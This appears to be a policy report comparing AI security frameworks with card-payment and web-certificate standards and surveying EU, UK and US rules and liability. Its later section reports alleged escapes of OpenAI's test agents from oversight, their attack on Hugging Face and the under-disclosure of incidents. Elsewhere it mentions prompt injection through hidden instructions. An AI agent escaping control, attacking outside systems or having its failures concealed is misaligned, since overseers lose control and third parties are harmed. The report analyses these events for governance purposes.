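Large providers often protect systems better than their customers could. Smith told Congress that Microsoft detected 345 million attacks on its customers every day, far more than any insurer would see. When Microsoft invalidated the stolen key, it protected every customer at once. If thousands of organisations had been running their own mail servers, each would have had to make the repair itself.

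Criminals also steal credentials from customers and use them to access AI models at the customer's expense, which security specialists call "LLMjacking". Greig reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw bills of more than $100,000 in a single day and as much as $1 million in total. A provider can help by setting spending limits, but the customer still has to protect its own keys.

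Relying on a few large providers creates concentration risk, the danger that one failure harms many customers at once. Suppose 1,000 insurers each run their own system, and each has a 2% chance of a serious breach in any year. About 20 will be breached in an average year, and the number will nearly always be between 10 and 30. If all of them move to one provider with a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes every customer, the average falls to ten a year, but all 1,000 are breached together in about one year out of 100 and none in the other years.

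Each insurer is right to move, because doing so halves its own risk. But the companies that insure the insurers, and breach investigators, could cope with 20 cases a year far more easily than with 1,000 at once. The provider's 1% risk may also rise, because a system that holds the files of 1,000 insurers attracts better attackers than one that holds a single insurer's. No insurer gains by picking a less popular provider just to spread the industry's risk, so customers' choices won't limit the concentration.

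## What happened when other industries wrote their own security standards?

Card payments have long been concentrated, as AI services are now becoming. A few networks connect nearly every shop to nearly every bank, and one careless shop can expose cards from thousands of banks. The card companies responded by writing the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) and requiring everyone who handles card data to follow it. The standard has been in force for about 20 years, so it has a record of breaches, lawsuits and tests that AI frameworks don't have yet.

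### Who wrote the card standard, and how does it bind a shop?

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and the Japanese company JCB at first ran separate security programmes, and merchants complained about having to satisfy each one. The five companies agreed on a joint standard in December 2004 and founded the PCI Security Standards Council in September 2006 to maintain it. The standard has 12 main requirements, such as protecting stored card numbers and keeping software secure. By 2009 the Council counted more than 225 detailed requirements under these 12, with 525 tests.

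PCI DSS binds merchants in the United States through a chain of contracts rather than a federal regulation. The Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, described this chain in *Paymentech, L.L.C. v. Landry's Incorporated* (2023). Visa and Mastercard have contracts with two kinds of bank: issuers, which give cards to consumers, and acquirers, which process payments for merchants. The acquirer's contract with the merchant includes the card networks' rules, including PCI DSS. A merchant therefore has to follow Visa's rules even though it has no contract with Visa.

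Larger merchants face closer checks. According to Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, merchants with more than six million card transactions a year need an on-site audit by a Council-approved assessor. Those with fewer than one million, including most online merchants, instead fill in a questionnaire about themselves and pass a quarterly scan, in which a scanning company probes their website from outside.

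The Council approves scanning companies after they pay a fee and undergo a trial on a test site, but the merchant still chooses and pays its own scanner. Ross Anderson criticised the same arrangement in the Common Criteria, where vendors shopped around for a lenient evaluator.

### One breach and a $20 million bill

Landry's, an American company that owns restaurants, hotels and casinos, used JPMorgan Chase as its acquirer. Between May 2014 and December 2015, hackers copied data from about 180,000 Visa and Mastercard cards as Landry's processed payments. Landry's hired Mandiant, an investigator the card networks had approved. Mandiant found that Landry's had let people into its corporate network remotely without a second proof of identity, and that staff shared an administrator password and did not change it regularly. Both practices broke PCI DSS.

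The issuers now had to refund fraudulent charges and replace cards. They had no contract with Landry's, so the networks collected on their behalf. Visa charged Chase about $12.5 million. Mastercard charged it about $10.5 million, then reduced that by about $3 million after Chase appealed. Together, the charges came to roughly $110 for each exposed card. The networks keep only a management fee and must pass the rest to the issuers. Chase's contract let it recover the whole amount from Landry's, and when Landry's refused to pay, Chase sued and won.

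This chain improves on the AI contracts described earlier because it compensates the banks that suffered the loss with money from the company whose poor security let the hackers in, and no bank has to prove its case in court. The claimants in the insurer's $4 million leak have no similar arrangement.

But the networks' rules also let them decide whether a merchant broke the standard and how much its acquirer owes, and the same network hears any appeal. Landry's argued that a court should decide whether it had complied. The Fifth Circuit held that under the contract the networks' own finding was enough, regardless of how strong Mandiant's report was as evidence. It also held that Landry's couldn't sue the networks to get the money back, because it had paid a debt it owed under its own contract.

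The wording of Landry's contract mattered a great deal, because it expressly named the card networks' charges. Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* describes a breach at the Texas retailer Spec's, which investigators also found had violated PCI DSS. Its payment processor, First Data, withheld $6.2 million of Spec's card takings. Spec's got the money back because its contract excluded liability for indirect losses, and the courts counted the networks' charges as indirect losses. Anthropic and OpenAI use the same kind of clause to protect themselves from liability for their customers' lost profits.

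### Did the standard protect the card companies?

Merchants complained to Congress about PCI DSS at a March 2009 hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010). David Hogan of the National Retail Federation, the largest association of American retailers, called the standard largely a tool for moving risk off the balance sheets of banks and card companies. The subcommittee's chairwoman said compliance cost the largest merchants up to $18 million a year.

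The complaint also concerned a weakness the card companies hadn't fixed. Anyone who copied the data on an American card at that time could make a working duplicate. PCI DSS gave millions of shops a long list of duties for guarding that data but didn't make the card companies fix the cards, which would have made the data less useful to steal. Britain had begun moving to cards with a chip and a PIN, and its losses on card transactions fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, according to figures read out at the hearing. The gain was smaller than these figures suggest, because thieves took copied British cards to countries without chips, and counterfeit fraud against British customers rose 46% between 2006 and 2007.

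Retailers had two smaller complaints of the same kind. Michael Jones, chief information officer of the craft retailer Michaels, said the company kept card numbers only because banks asked for them when a customer disputed a purchase. The retail federation had proposed in 2007 that shops keep just an authorisation code and a shortened receipt, and Hogan said the card industry dismissed the idea without discussing its merits. Jones also said Michaels encrypted card numbers inside its network but had to decrypt them before sending them to its bank, which didn't accept encrypted transactions. The company had been asking for a change for three years.

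The card industry responded to most of these criticisms. Visa said it didn't require merchants to keep card numbers and had campaigned to persuade them to stop. Jones replied that Visa's rule was little help if the merchant's bank couldn't trace a sale without the number. On encryption, the Council's general manager, Robert Russo, said that merchants themselves had called it prohibitively expensive, and that none of the more than 350 organisations consulted in 2007 had asked for it. Michaels had never joined the Council's consultations. Visa also said that it had undergone an independent PCI DSS assessment every year, and that issuing banks bore most fraud losses. Jones said retailers bore most of them, and neither Jones nor Visa gave a breakdown that would settle the question.

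Russo also defended the way the Council worked. More than 500 companies commented on drafts, and a board of 21 advisers, two-thirds of them elected, included Wal-Mart and British Airways. But the board could only advise, and the five card companies made the decisions. In a later letter to the retail federation, the PCI Security Standards Council refused to build national norms, including American ones, into the standard because companies that sell across borders couldn't work with a different version for each country. That is a sound argument for one international standard, but it has no bearing on who should control it.

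In a 2016 letter, the federation asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the Council on antitrust grounds, saying that the Council met none of the federal government's principles for voluntary standards bodies (Fortune, 2016). The Council called the letter's assertions unfounded, according to Retail Dive.

### What do scholars make of the arrangement?

Epstein and Brown give the most favourable account in *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* (2008). They argue that no single party can prevent card fraud at the lowest cost, because one sale can involve a cardholder, a merchant, two banks and a network, and a thief needs only one of them to be careless. Each party therefore has to be assigned its task, and they doubt that a public body would know enough to do this better than the industry. If the terms became too harsh, merchants could stop taking cards.

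That last step is the weak one. Jones told Congress that a retailer like Michaels couldn't survive without accepting Visa, which is hard to dispute for a national chain. Levitin (2011), in *Private Disordering*, starts from the same point and argues that so many participants can't really bargain over losses, so the strongest party sets the rules. Losses then often fall on whoever is least able to leave the system, even if that party can do little to prevent fraud. As evidence, Levitin notes that nearly identical payment systems have different liability rules and security standards in different countries, so at least some of those rules and standards can't be the best available.

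The difference between countries doesn't show which rule is wrong. Landry's could have prevented its breach cheaply. Levitin's argument is stronger when applied to the card's design, which merchants couldn't change.

Morse and Raval (2012) defend the system in *Private ordering in light of the law*, arguing that it has worked well enough for people to keep trusting cards, that complete security isn't achievable, and that consumers would probably end up paying for any new regulation. But people may also trust cards because US law limits their losses from fraud (to $50 on a credit card), so their trust is weak evidence that merchants protect card data well. Morse and Raval also concede that small firms can't bear security costs as easily as large ones, a problem they think neither private rules nor legislation solves easily.

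Levitin later gave a more balanced view in *Commentary*, presented at a Federal Reserve conference in 2015. Industry bodies tend to be quicker and more expert than governments, Levitin said, but they overlook harm to people who aren't represented in them, and market power distorts their rules much as politics distorts public ones. On this view, it makes sense for experts to write technical requirements, but the rules on who pays need closer scrutiny because they determine which security measures companies adopt.

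American cards eventually got chips without a law requiring them. Cooper and Zywicki, in *Chips, PINs, and the Law and Economics of Payment Card Fraud*, credit a private "liability shift", which made any merchant or issuer that hadn't adopted chips bear the resulting fraud losses. It took effect for most American shops in October 2015, about a decade after Britain's change. They see it as a success for private rules, and argue that the PIN requirement retailers wanted would probably have been wasteful. The episode supports both sides of the debate over private rules, because the card companies could fix the design through contracts alone but went ten years without doing so.

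### How good were the checks?

To test the scanning companies, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside, and ordered scans as an ordinary customer would. After each scan, they fixed only what the company required, then ordered another, until the shop passed. The table gives the paper's totals.

| Scanner | Price per year | Approved by the Council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
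|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | $804 | No | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $236 | No | 16 | 20 |

All six passed a shop that still sent customers' login details unencrypted and was open to SQL injection, the database attack described earlier. Some found a database reachable from the internet, which is an automatic failure under the Council's guidelines, and passed the shop anyway.

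Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 4 runs on scanner 1's technology, so a merchant could get the same result for a sixth of the price, and the $250 service left fewer flaws than the $2,995 one. A merchant that mainly wants the certificate has little reason to pay for scanner 2, which would give it the most repairs to do. Anderson's argument predicts this, though the test can't show that leniency wins customers. The test covered six of about 100 companies, and some flaws are hard to find without disrupting a live site.

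Rahaman and colleagues then ran a light scan on 1,203 real shopping sites, looking for 17 kinds of flaw. They found at least one violation of PCI DSS on 94% of the sites, and on 86% they found a violation that should have made the site lose its compliant status. These figures suggest that shops often don't follow the standard and scanners often don't enforce it, although a violation isn't a breach and many of these sites may never lose a card number.

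On-site audits, which these tests didn't cover, have also failed. The grocery chain Hannaford received its PCI DSS certification on 28 February 2008, one day after it learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. Heartland, a payment processor, had also been validated before a breach that, according to Sullivan in *The Changing Nature of U.S. Card Payment Fraud*, exposed 130 million card records. Target was considered compliant when it lost 40 million card records in 2013.

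In March 2016 the FTC ordered nine assessment companies to explain how they measure compliance, how they deal with the companies they assess, and what else they sell, including investigations after a breach. Mandiant, which had reported on Landry's a month earlier, was one of the nine. The FTC was gathering information and accused nobody of wrongdoing. In a note to clients, *FTC Launches Study of Assessment Process for Payment Card Industry* (2016), the law firm Ropes & Gray saw little point in the study, since banks reimburse consumers for card fraud and real harm to them is therefore unlikely. But consumers still spend time replacing cards and pay part of the cost of fraud through prices.

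### Did PCI DSS reduce fraud?

Nobody knows how large the standard's effect was. At the 2009 hearing, the chairwoman asked for hard evidence, and the Council replied that it kept no statistics on breaches. It later wrote that evidence of a standard's effect "must be inferential", and pointed to historically low fraud rates.

Russo's favourite evidence was that the Council had never found a breached company in full compliance at the time of the breach. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because investigators will nearly always find a violation if the standard is long enough. If a company met each of 225 requirements on 99% of days, and lapses were independent, it would meet all 225 on only about 10% of days. Investigators who arrived after a breach would then find a violation about nine times out of ten, even if compliance made no difference to the risk. Real lapses tend to cluster, so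 the true figure would differ. The networks' right to charge the acquirer also depends on finding a violation.

Verizon, which assesses merchants and investigates breaches, has published the best long-run figures on compliance with PCI DSS. Of the organisations it checked between annual assessments, 55.4% were fully compliant in 2016 and 27.9% in 2019. If PCI DSS were the main protection for card data, breaches should have risen as compliance fell, but Verizon's clients aren't a random sample and other defences improved over the same years.

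Those other defences are the main obstacle to measuring the effect of PCI DSS. Chips, software that spots unusual purchases, and the move to online shopping all changed fraud while the standard was in force. Nearly every merchant that took cards was subject to it, so there is no similar group to compare them with. Comparing companies that complied early with those that complied late is also unreliable, because the early ones may have been better run.

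The evidence is more direct for one part of PCI DSS, its ban on merchants keeping certain data after a sale, such as the full contents of the magnetic stripe. Visa's head of fraud investigations testified that thieves who broke in used to find up to five years of such records, but no longer did. Whatever else had changed, thieves couldn't steal data that merchants had deleted. Jones, a critic, concluded that card data was safer than before PCI DSS but would probably have become safer even without it, which may be the fairest overall verdict.

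### Browsers against certificate companies

Website security has a different history, because the companies that wrote its rules didn't all want the same thing. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a digital file showing that the site controls the address it uses. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files, usually for a fee. A careless authority could issue a certificate for the bank's address to a criminal, who could then impersonate the bank. The authority's customers would lose nothing, since they only wanted certificates quickly and cheaply.

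Browser makers have a reason to care because their users are the ones deceived. They also have a powerful sanction, since each browser contains a list of the certificate authorities it accepts. If Google removes an authority from Chrome, visitors to its customers' sites see a warning instead.

Certificate authorities and browser makers founded the CA/Browser Forum in 2005, and in 2011 they adopted minimum rules for issuing certificates. A proposal needs support from two-thirds of the authorities that vote and a majority of the browser makers, so neither group can write the Forum's rules alone. The Forum can't punish anyone. Each browser maker decides for itself which authorities to accept.

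Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities. In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission, which Symantec attributed to internal testing. Google then required Symantec to record every new certificate in searchable public logs. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an outside researcher, found more improper certificates in such logs. By March, Google said that the number of certificates in question had grown from 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years by partners that Symantec hadn't properly supervised. Symantec called this exaggerated, accepted that only the 127 were improper, and said that they had harmed nobody.

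Google went ahead anyway and set a timetable for Chrome to stop accepting certificates from Symantec's old systems in two steps, in April and October 2018. Mozilla adopted a similar plan for Firefox. In August 2017 Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor, for $950 million and a stake of about 30% in that company. Symantec had a very large share of the market, yet it lost the right to issue certificates on its own systems without the involvement of a court or regulator, or proof that anyone had been harmed.

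The browser makers had commercial interests too. Google had set up its own certificate authority two months before it moved against Symantec, and its power over Symantec came from Chrome's dominance. Even Google had to move slowly, because an immediate ban would have broken a large part of the web. Mozilla delayed its last step because more than 1% of the million most popular sites still used Symantec certificates.

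The audits were no better designed than those for cards, because certificate authorities also choose and pay their auditors. Symantec's auditors did report some problems. According to Mozilla's public list of Symantec's failings, the audit for the year to November 2015 was qualified because of unauthorised staff access to certificate issuance and missing log reviews. But Ayer, an outsider with no client to please, found the improper certificates that led to the 2017 dispute, and he could do so because the certificate logs were public.

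The browser makers can also set stricter rules than the Forum agrees to. In 2019 most authorities voted against a proposal to shorten the life of certificates to about 13 months, while every browser maker that voted supported it. A shorter life limits the damage from a bad certificate but makes customers renew more often. Apple imposed the limit through its Safari browser in 2020, and the authorities had to comply.

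### What carries over to AI frameworks?

| | PCI DSS | Website certificates | Most vendor AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the rules | Card companies, after consulting others | Certificate authorities and browser makers, voting separately | Vendors |
| Who must follow them | Anyone who handles card data, by contract | Authorities that want browsers to accept their certificates | Nobody, unless a contract says so |
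| Who checks | Assessors and scanners paid by the merchant | Auditors paid by the authority, and anyone who reads the logs | Usually the organisation itself |
| What follows a failure | Charges, or loss of the right to take cards | Browsers reject the certificates | Nothing under the framework |

Most AI frameworks are neither binding nor audited, so the organizations that write them can't yet use them the way the card companies used PCI DSS. For example, an insurer pays no fine for ignoring Google's catalog. They are also fairer than PCI DSS in one respect, because Google and CoSAI both assign duties to the companies that design the models.

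A vendor framework could become binding through contracts, as PCI DSS did. Microsoft already offers its copyright indemnity only to customers who use certain safeguards, and CoSAI tells customers to write its division of duties into their agreements. If a model provider required customers to follow a catalog as long as Databricks', which has 73 controls, an insurer that had each control in place on 99% of days would have all 73 in place on just under half of them, again assuming that lapses are independent. After a leak, the provider would have an even chance or better of finding a violation, and could argue that the insurer had broken the contract. If the provider also had the final say on compliance, as Visa does, the insurer would be in the same position as Landry's. No major provider's standard terms go this far, but nothing in the frameworks would prevent it.

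Paid assessors would be a greater weakness in AI security than in card security. A scanner can check whether a site encrypts its login page, but resistance to prompt injection is a rate that varies with the attack and the model version. A lenient assessor would therefore have far more room to pass a client without saying anything false.

The card networks' system for shifting fraud losses between banks would be hard to copy for AI. Visa can collect from one bank and pay another because every transaction runs through its network, and fraud eventually appears on someone's statement. If an AI assistant leaks a medical file, no central body learns of it, and nobody can look up what the file was worth.

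The closest counterparts to browser makers in AI are the platforms that host many companies' models. OpenRouter came close to playing this role when it removed three inference providers after the prompt thefts of 2026. A platform could also refuse any model whose maker didn't publish failure rates from an outside test. But platforms earn money on each model they host, whereas browser makers earn nothing from the certificate authorities they accept. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also host their own models.

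Models are also harder to replace than certificates. A site that lost its Symantec certificate could install another company's within hours, and visitors wouldn't notice. The insurer needs about two months to check its assistant on a new model. A platform that expelled a popular model would therefore hurt its own customers first, and the model's maker would know it. If customers had alternative models ready and tests that worked on any of them, they would be protected against an outage, and a threat of expulsion would be more credible.

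Public evidence may be the easiest feature to copy. Unlike certificates, which are public by nature, prompts and incident reports contain private data, so AI providers couldn't log everything publicly. But they could publish model changes, known weaknesses and standard test results in a form outsiders can search, and someone like Andrew Ayer would need little more than that to start investigating.

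## What do governments and independent bodies require of providers?

Andrew Ayer could investigate Symantec because its certificates were public. AI providers publish much less, but since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand their documents, test their models and fine them. Some public rules and standards also place more demands on model providers than vendors' frameworks do, for instance on model changes and the use of customers' data. Although a provider that fails may have to answer to a regulator, these measures do little to shift financial losses to it, and its business customers still bear most of their own.

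### What does the EU AI Act ask of model providers?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks. Providers must document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The public summary goes further than Google's catalog, which doesn't call for model creators to show anyone what they trained on.

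Providers of the most advanced models have additional duities because those models may pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55, as published by activeMind.legal, requires these providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that they should test their models by attacking them, particularly before the first release.

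A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its chapter on the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits each signatory to write a framework for managing systemic risk and to carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market. ALLAI (2025) explains that the provider must reduce any unacceptable risk before going ahead. Each provider still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must justify them and send the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. The office can now challenge those criteria.

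The Code's security measures are meant to prevent the theft of a model and unauthorised release or access, according to ASIS International. They cover theft, for which CoSAI's framework has no specific duty, but they do little for an insurer whose assistant leaks data after following a hidden instruction in a PDF. The Code would cover such a leak only if it formed part of a systemic risk.

The rules are better suited to harm caused by a provider's own models. The Commission counts loss of control among the systemic risks, and the Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout development as well as after release, so it covers a dangerous model that is still being tested and has no customers. By contrast, Google's framework assigns responsibility for rogue actions to the companies that use models.

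### Can the AI Office enforce this?

The AI Office can request information, obtain access to models and order corrective measures. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers, and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's agents in September, said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

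Its staff is small for this work, though a regulator that relies on providers to report their own failures needs enough people to notice unreported ones. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

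Companies that build on general-purpose models can report a provider's violations through a channel the AI Office has opened. PPC Land notes that they have to identify themselves. A small company may therefore hesitate to accuse a supplier it can't easily replace, though the Commission promises to treat the reports confidentially.

The EU has also delayed the Act's strictest rules for AI systems, which cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring or pricing health insurance. Article 15 requires those systems to resist poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail, which is the closest the Act comes to a rule on prompt injection. It applies to the company that provides the finished system, so an insurer that built its own pricing system would have to comply even if the weakness lay in someone else's model. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these rules to December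 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI used in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment did not postpone the duties of model providers, and it gave the AI Office more power over those providers.

### What do the other rules and standards add?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers connected hardware and software. From December 2027, manufacturers must sell products with secure default settings, check the components they build in, and supply security updates. Most can assess their own products for compliance. An earlier duty, which applies from 11 September 2026, gives a manufacturer 24 hours to warn the authorities once it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. The Act largely leaves out software that customers only use online, so it gives little protection to an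 insurer that rents a hosted model.

The Cyber Resilience Act bears on the dispute over the Model Context Protocol, in which OX Security wanted safer defaults in the official libraries and Anthropic left the matter to developers. The Act would put the main duties on companies that sell products built with those libraries, much as Anthropic argued. The foundation that now maintains the protocol would probably count as an open-source steward, which has lighter duties and faces no fines. The Act therefore has the same weakness as Anthropic's position, because many companies would have to make a repair that the maintainers could make once.

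The British government's code of practice on AI cyber security, published in January 2025, gives more detail on the relationship between a model's developer and the company that deploys it. Its 13 principles use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. If a developer can't resolve a security threat, it shall tell the companies that operate the system. An outside developer shall also tell them how it uses, stores and accesses people's data, including whether it retrains models on the data or lets employees review it. Developers should help operators cope with model changes, for instance through preview access and versioned APIs.

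The last two provisions address gaps in the vendor frameworks. Google judges the handling of user data against policies the provider usually writes, and CoSAI asks for a record of model changes but not for a chance to test them first. With preview access, the insurer could rerun its two months of checks before the new model started handling claims. These provisions would cost a provider little, so expense can't explain why the vendors left them out. However, the code's "developers" include anyone who creates or adapts a model or system, so an insurer that builds its own assistant has many of the same duties as the company that trained the model.

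The British code is voluntary. The European standards organisation ETSI turned it into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The standard is also voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a provider that follows one of the Act's own "harmonised" standards has met the duties that standard covers. Following EN 304 223 doesn't automatically give a provider that presumption.

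NIST, the US standards agency, is adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI. In August 2025 it proposed five sets of adapted controls, which it calls overlays. One is for AI developers and four are for organisations that use AI, including two for those using agents. Vendors' guidance has a similar balance, although NIST has nothing to sell. NIST's catalogue is mainly for federal agencies, which use far more AI than they develop, so a heavy focus on customers doesn't by itself show commercial bias.

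NIST also raised the risk of misbehaving agents before the Hugging Face break-in. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on the security of AI agents, though the request imposed no duty on anyone. It covered planted instructions, poisoned models, and agents that do harm with no attacker involved, for example by gaming the goal they were given. OpenAI's agents did much the same six months later.

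The Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law written for banks and insurers, covers the risk of losing a provider, which Google and Databricks omit. Since January 2025, it has required banks and insurers to have an exit plan for any technology supplier that supports a critical function. An insurer whose claims assistant supports such a function would have had to plan for something like the 19 days without Anthropic's newest models. The law makes the customer responsible for planning, but it also lets European supervisors inspect the most important suppliers directly.

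| Rule | Who must do what | Does it bind? | Who checks? | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models | Model providers document models; the most advanced also manage systemic risk and protect the model | Yes | AI Office | Corrective orders, fines, in extreme cases withdrawal |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories write and follow a risk framework | No, but it helps show compliance with the Act | AI Office | The provider must prove compliance another way, or faces penalties under the Act |
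| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers secure and update connected products | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | Usually the manufacturer first, then national authorities | Recalls, fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, including software | Yes, for products first sold or used after 9 December 2026 | Courts | Compensation |
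| UK code and EN 304 223 | Developers and operators secure AI throughout its life | No | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it | Nothing under the code or standard |
| NIST overlays | Users and developers choose suitable controls | Not for private companies | The organisation itself | Nothing under the overlays |

Vendors aren't the only source of voluntary guidance. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) noted that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. California's law on advanced AI, for example, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents.

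### Who pays when a model flaw exposes customers' data?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for people to claim for harm done by software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive counts software as a product even when a customer uses it over the internet. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a case is too technical for the claimant to prove, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and in some circumstances presume that the product was defective.

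Suppose the insurer in the earlier $4 million leak is European and its assistant went into use after that date. The attacker obtained 4,000 claimants' medical files. The insurer spent $600,000 on the investigation and notices and $2.4 million on settlements, and it lost $1 million in profit. Suppose also that ten claimants developed a diagnosed psychological illness because of the leak and each has a claim worth $20,000. These claims bring the total loss to $4.2 million.

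The directive doesn't help the insurer recover its investigation costs or lost profit, because only natural persons can claim. It doesn't help with the $2.4 million either. It covers the destruction or corruption of personal files, but the attacker only copied them, and a breach of privacy isn't enough for a claim. The claimants would have pursued the insurer under data protection law, which makes it responsible for the files it chose to process. The insurer could demand a contribution from the model provider if the provider had broken its own data protection duties, but supplying a model that is vulnerable to hidden instructions doesn't clearly break any.

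That leaves the ten people who became ill, whose medically recognised psychological harm is covered. They could claim the full $200,000 from either the insurer, which built the assistant, or the model provider, which made a defective component. The provider can't limit this liability by contract. Even if it paid the full amount, it would bear just under 5% of the total loss, and it might try to recover some of the money from the insurer under their contract.

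The ten claimants would first have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A provider could reply that everyone in the industry knows every model is open to prompt injection. Pointing to a rival model that resists nearly every attack wouldn't be enough, because under the directive a better product on the market doesn't in itself make another one defective. The claimants would have a stronger case if the provider had known of a practical fix and hadn't supplied it, because manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by missing security updates within their control.

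The AI Act leads to a different result. The insurer could complain to the AI Office, but the leak of 4,000 files is probably too small to count as a systemic risk, and nobody broke into the provider's systems. The insurer's best argument would concern documentation, because the Act requires providers to give companies that build on their models a good understanding of the models' capabilities and limitations. A provider that concealed a serious weakness would have broken the law. The maximum fine for a provider with $20 billion in annual turnover would be $600 million, 3,000 times the $200,000 liability cap in the insurer's contract.

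None of that money would go to the insurer, so the insurer and the ten claimants would bear the full $4.2 million unless they recovered it in another way. A fine can still give the provider a reason to take care, which is the main purpose of liability in Calabresi's theory. Here, it does so only for a weakness that the provider hid. If the provider disclosed a weakness that it could have reduced cheaply, neither the AI Act nor the directive makes it bear much of an ordinary business customer's loss.

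The European Commission proposed going further in 2022 with a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. American law varies by state and has a similar gap. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot proceed after the death of a teenager. But under the "economic loss rule", courts generally don't allow product-liability claims for purely financial losses, so businesses have to rely on their contracts.

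### Is a dangerous test a public nuisance?

California's suit against OpenAI concerns people who have no contract with the provider. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

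One of the suit's two legal grounds is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure tests and close monitoring. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

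The other is public nuisance, a doctrine about interference with rights that a community shares. States have used it against polluters and opioid companies. Here the shared interest is the safety of anything connected to the internet. The complaint argues that governments, businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is close to Calabresi's reasoning, since OpenAI could have isolated its tests far more cheaply than every possible target could have prepared for them. The claim also covers the bystanders that Google's, Databricks' and CoSAI's frameworks leave out.

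The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 violations, one for each loss of control, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted each person OpenAI misled. The order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI. None of these penalties would compensate Hugging Face for its costs.

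OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It said that since the attack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. In its complaint, California disputes that OpenAI cooperated, and accuses it of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI can reasonably object to being blamed alone for a problem other labs share, but that doesn't answer the charge that it promised safeguards it didn't have.

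The case is still at the complaint stage, so no court has tested the allegations. Bonta defended the suit again in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The nuisance claim is the less certain of the two. Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a similar claim against an opioid maker in 2021 because it thought nuisance law was unsuited to the sale of lawful products. California may avoid that objection because its claim concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, not a product it sold.

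### How independent are these bodies?

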